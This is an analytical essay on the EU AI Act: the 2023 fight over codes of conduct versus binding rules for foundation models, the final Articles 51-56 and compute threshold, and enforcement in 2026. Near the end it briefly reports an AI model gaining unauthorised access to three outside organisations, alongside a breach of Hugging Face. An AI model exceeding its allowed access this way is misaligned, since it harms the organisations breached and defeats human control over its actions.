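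The difficulty is that the United States and China have not joined, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) points out. Britain and France, which hosted earlier summits, were also missing from the Finnish presidency's published list. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep pressing for an agreement and says that talks continue in the G7 and elsewhere. She acknowledges that Washington opposes international regulation because it fears it would harm innovation, and President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". In Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), sceptics of von der Leyen's plans note that most leading developers are based outside Europe. An institution without the US or China could still share expertise, but it would have no obvious way to verify what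 happens inside their laboratories.

Some companies have been more willing than Washington. Teige (2026) reported in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that several of the largest joined governments and researchers in a declaration in Paris on 9 November. The participants promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to alert others when something serious goes wrong. The Finnish and Norwegian leaders now have a promise of part of what they asked for.

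### Would American rules resemble Europe's?

Tudorache visited Washington in September 2023 and told Axios that Congress had a "driving energy" he had never seen before. He said the Senate working group led by Chuck Schumer was having conversations that Europe had had three years earlier. Schumer had said that the EU moved too fast. Tudorache disagreed and predicted that the American result would "not be very different from ours", though perhaps with separate rules for different industries instead of one general law.

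So far he has been wrong. Three months later The Christian Science Monitor's *Can AI outsmart Europe’s bid to regulate it?* found that Congress was far from agreeing on whether to legislate any limits. Uuk noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that by August 2025 the Trump administration had an action plan that aimed to deregulate AI. Tudorache had described the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023 as a temporary way "to plug in the gap", but the White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and the bills on advanced AI before Congress have not become law.

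Tudorache said "sooner or later", so a federal law could still prove him right, but his reasoning has held up less well. He took the mood among the people he met in Congress as a sign of what Congress would pass, and he seems to have given little weight to the chance that a new administration would want the opposite.

In the later interview with Governance Intelligence, he gave two broader reasons why other countries would follow Europe. Companies that met European standards would tend to apply them elsewhere (the "Brussels effect"), and people in other societies were demanding rules of their own accord. The second reason looks stronger today, given the range of countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. The first is more doubtful where legislation is concerned. The New York Times report that Uuk summarises calls the AI Act a former blueprint that has become a "cautionary tale", with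 key high-risk rules delayed and the Commission undecided on whether to regulate more if other countries do not. If European and American rules do become similar, it may be partly because Europe changed its own.

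## The November 2023 dispute over self-regulation and its outcome

In September 2023, two months before France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, Tudorache told Axios that such codes did not work. He said that six or seven years after adopting its voluntary code on misinformation, the EU had realised that "solely with voluntary compliance you're not achieving anything". He saw the same weakness in the promises AI companies were making to the White House.

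The comparison is partly fair. Social networks earn money from attention, including the attention that false stories attract, so following the misinformation code meant acting against their own interest. Developers of foundation models have a commercial reason to test their products, because customers don't want a model that invents figures or leaks their data. But the comparison holds for people who are not customers, such as job applicants ranked by a client's software, because developers have much less reason to spend money protecting them. Tudorache's distrust of codes was consistent with the self-assessment he had favoured in 2022, because companies would have assessed themselves against binding rules.

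Tudorache was confident that Parliament's provision on foundation models would survive. "I don't see any scenario in which it disappears", he told Fleming-Jones the day before the trilogue of 24 October (*EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*). He expected the negotiators to refine which models it covered, using technical criteria they were still working out. He thought the definition would certainly include ChatGPT, because it was "at the top of the food chain", and that one more trilogue, in mid-November, could produce a deal.

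### From a tiered draft to a walkout

Spain, which held the Council presidency, had proposed sorting foundation models into tiers. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models/General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement that the German developer Aleph Alpha joined, describes the plan. Every foundation model would face some transparency requirements, "very capable" ones would face more, and general-purpose systems with many users would have separate rules. After the October trilogue, a deal along these lines seemed close. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, report that Parliament had dropped its plan to regulate all foundation models alike. This change addressed the best objection to Article 28b, that it placed the same demands on a university with a modest model as on OpenAI.

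The presidency's draft of 5 November would have required every provider to document what its model could and could not do, and to show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them, assess their systemic risks and accept audits. Two days later the presidency proposed that the Commission alone should enforce some of these duties, with the power to demand access to a model, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

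On 8 November the offices of Tudorache and Benifei sent other members their reaction, with a first set of criteria for identifying the most powerful models. The Council wanted the Commission to define the criteria within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Parliament wanted them in the Act itself, so that legislators would decide.

The next day, in a Council working group, France, Germany and Italy turned against any binding rules for foundation models. On 10 November Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate, according to Table.Media. Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, told IAPP that when he left the room, he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing.

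Tudorache spoke at IAPP's congress in Brussels five days after the walkout. He called foundation models the "most difficult" of three open questions, the others being biometric identification and how far to centralise enforcement. "There are strong forces at play here", he said, adding that Parliament wanted neither to under-regulate nor to over-regulate the models. He wanted to settle all three questions together at the trilogue on 6 December. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that, on the day of Tudorache's speech, Benifei said leaving the model rules to later implementing acts might end the deadlock, though he did not want to delegate them.

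### The case for codes of conduct

On 18 November the three governments circulated a non-paper, an informal position document, that called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish data sheets describing their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that the governments wanted no sanctions at first and would introduce them only after systematic breaches and a proper analysis of what had gone wrong. An official in Parliament told Euractiv that the non-paper was "a declaration of war".

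The governments mainly argued that the risk lies in how AI is applied, not in the technology itself. The same model can write a birthday poem or help rank asylum seekers, and only the second use can seriously harm someone. Their proposal would have kept the Act's full requirements for that second use. Tudorache and the French government had switched positions since 2022. That year, he had told Allen nearly the same thing the governments were now arguing, while France had drafted duties for developers of general-purpose AI in May, during its Council presidency.

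According to Table.Media, the governments also objected to putting untested norms into law. This objection had some force in 2023, because there was no accepted way to measure how capable or dangerous a model was. A regulation can take years to amend, whereas companies and officials can revise a code in months. The proposed codes would also have followed principles that the G7 had just agreed. Delaying sanctions also made some sense, because if the codes failed, the EU would know which duties companies had neglected and could write narrower rules.

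The dispute was also about what the rules would cost European developers. Testing and paperwork are largely fixed costs, so they take up a larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, made roughly this point about Aleph Alpha, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. On another occasion he said, "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much". Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, told TIME that only rules for applications would be enforceable.

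Gabriele Mazzini, the lead author of the Commission's 2021 proposal, has since given the sceptics some support. In Spence's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, he describes the EU's approach as too complex, too broad and too rigid. He would now start sector by sector, with a few clear high-risk uses and "real, courageous exemptions" for small companies. But he is criticising the whole Act, including the decision to cover every industry in one law, so his criticism is at least as much an argument against regulating too many uses as against regulating models.

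### Replies to the non-paper

Voss publicly rejected the proposal. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, quotes his argument that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information obligations, which was what Parliament wanted in the Act. If he was right, the two sides disagreed less about what developers should do than about whether those obligations would be enforceable.

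Parliament's negotiating team, which included Tudorache, replied in a discussion paper later that week. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) quotes the team's view that an approach "based entirely on self-regulation cannot produce safe AI systems". Tudorache had made a similar point to Axios.

In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, Bareis (2023) answered the argument about cost by objecting that the non-paper would shift compliance costs from the biggest AI companies to the thousands of small firms and public agencies that build on their models. Europe has many more companies that buy models than train them, so a policy meant to help European business might have burdened most of it. The cost argument was strong against Parliament's June text, which applied to every foundation model, but much weaker against the Spanish draft, whose stricter duties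 would have fallen mainly on American companies. The three governments also opposed that draft, perhaps because they hoped Mistral and Aleph Alpha would one day build models powerful enough for the top tier.

The influence of those two companies is hard to measure. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counts 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. In its lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha argued for regulating only the applications of models, which became the German government's position. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, who was President Macron's digital minister until 2022 and had said in that job that "we need more regulation". Both companies had excellent access, and the timing suggests that their lobbying may have had an effect. But Don't Spy EU's *Italy sides up with France and Germany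 against the AI Act* notes that the main French and German business federations, Medef and BDI, also backed the non-paper. Both governments were also already spending heavily on their AI industries, so they may not have needed much persuading.

Aleph Alpha's position was less consistent than the governments'. In October its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said he would regulate use cases "but foundational technology not at all". The European AI Forum statement, which the company joined that month, proposed duties for all foundation models and heavier duties for developers of closed models. Those developers would have needed outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards.

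### The December deal

On 19 November the Commission offered a compromise that replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and kept two tiers, with documentation for all models and additional monitoring for those posing a systemic risk. It relied on non-binding codes of practice and did not mention sanctions. On 27 November the negotiators had still not agreed. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that Parliament would accept a code if binding duties came with it, while the presidency refused to go beyond codes.

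The presidency gave way within two weeks. The final trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December, and the negotiators settled the model rules within its first 22 hours, according to Agence Europe. They then spent longer on police use of AI. Some governments remained unhappy and discussed reopening the talks, but the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024 and Parliament did so on 13 March.

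*The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) explains the resulting rules article by article. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's new supervisory body, and tell companies that build on their models how they work. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and, according to *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023), provide a detailed summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU. Providers of free, open-source models have lighter duties unless their models pose a systemic risk.

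Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and the hardware they run on from attack.

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a test that Genna finds close to circular. The law therefore also presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, for example because they have many business users.

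### Working out the threshold

Engineers estimate training compute as roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13) takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, operations, so the presumption does not apply. With 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. The threshold for a model of this size is about 16.7 trillion tokens, though the model does not change in any particular way at that point.

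The European AI Forum had objected in October that computing power is a poor indicator of risk and that any fixed figure would need constant updating. The second objection is stronger, because as developers learn to get more out of each operation, a model below the threshold can match one that used to be above it. But a developer can calculate compute before training starts, whereas it can test for dangerous capabilities only once a model exists. The threshold is defensible as a first filter that the Commission can correct. It was also a compromise in the early November argument, since Parliament got a criterion in the Act and the Commission got the power to change it.

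### What each side won

Agence Europe thought that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed", while Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that most of the binding obligations Parliament had proposed were gone. Both are right. Parliament got more than the non-paper had proposed, since the duties are binding and carry fines, but it gave up a great deal of Article 28b. The provider of a model below the threshold has to describe the model but has no general duty to make it safer. At the time, experts thought that only GPT-4 was above the threshold. In the recruitment example, the developer of a model below it would have to give the firm documentation, but Article 53 would not oblige the developer to correct the bias against certain surnames. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable".

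Article 56 kept the codes of practice as a way for providers to show that they meet their legal duties. A provider that doesn't sign must show this in some other way. According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, scientists and civil society help draft the code alongside companies. This arrangement gave the three governments the flexibility they wanted and still met Tudorache's objection, because a company that ignores the code remains bound by the law. The first code was published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Mistral signed it, but Meta refused.

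### Enforcement in 2026

The duties for new models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers therefore had obligations without fines for a year, much as the non-paper had proposed, except that the law fixed the date when this would end. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These maximum fines are higher than those Parliament voted for in June 2023.

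In 2026, an omnibus law postponed the Act's high-risk rules. The three governments had wanted firm rules for uses and codes for models, but for now the EU has nearly the opposite. In the recruitment example, the model's developer already has duties under the Act, while most of those for the firm that ranks the CVs do not yet apply.

Tudorache had wanted central enforcement since 2022, and he had repeated at the IAPP congress that national enforcement alone would not be enough. He left Parliament in 2024. In a later CSIS interview, *The European Perspective on AI Governance with Dragoș Tudorache*, he discussed the future of the AI Office, the balance between innovation and regulation, and AI's growing demand for energy.

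The office's first big test was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, together with a second incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

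By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, explains that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. This modestly supports Tudorache's view of voluntary commitments, since a regulator with only a code of conduct could have done little more than ask again. The Commission is now assessing the replies and could open formal investigations as early as December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

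Lawyers dispute whether the Act's exemption for testing protects the two companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) both raise the question. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development and prototyping before their release. Read literally, the definition means that a company has no duties for a model that is not yet on sale, whatever the model does. The best reply is that Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development, sale and use. That reply is strong if the company already sells the model it was testing, but weak if the model was a research version it never meant to sell.

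Parliament's own negotiators had asked for such an exclusion in the November 2023 paper in which they rejected self-regulation. To leave room for innovation, they proposed exempting basic research, development and pre-commercial prototyping. Tudorache had made a similar assumption in his 2022 example, that code which is not on the market affects nobody. That has been harder to believe since the Hugging Face breach.
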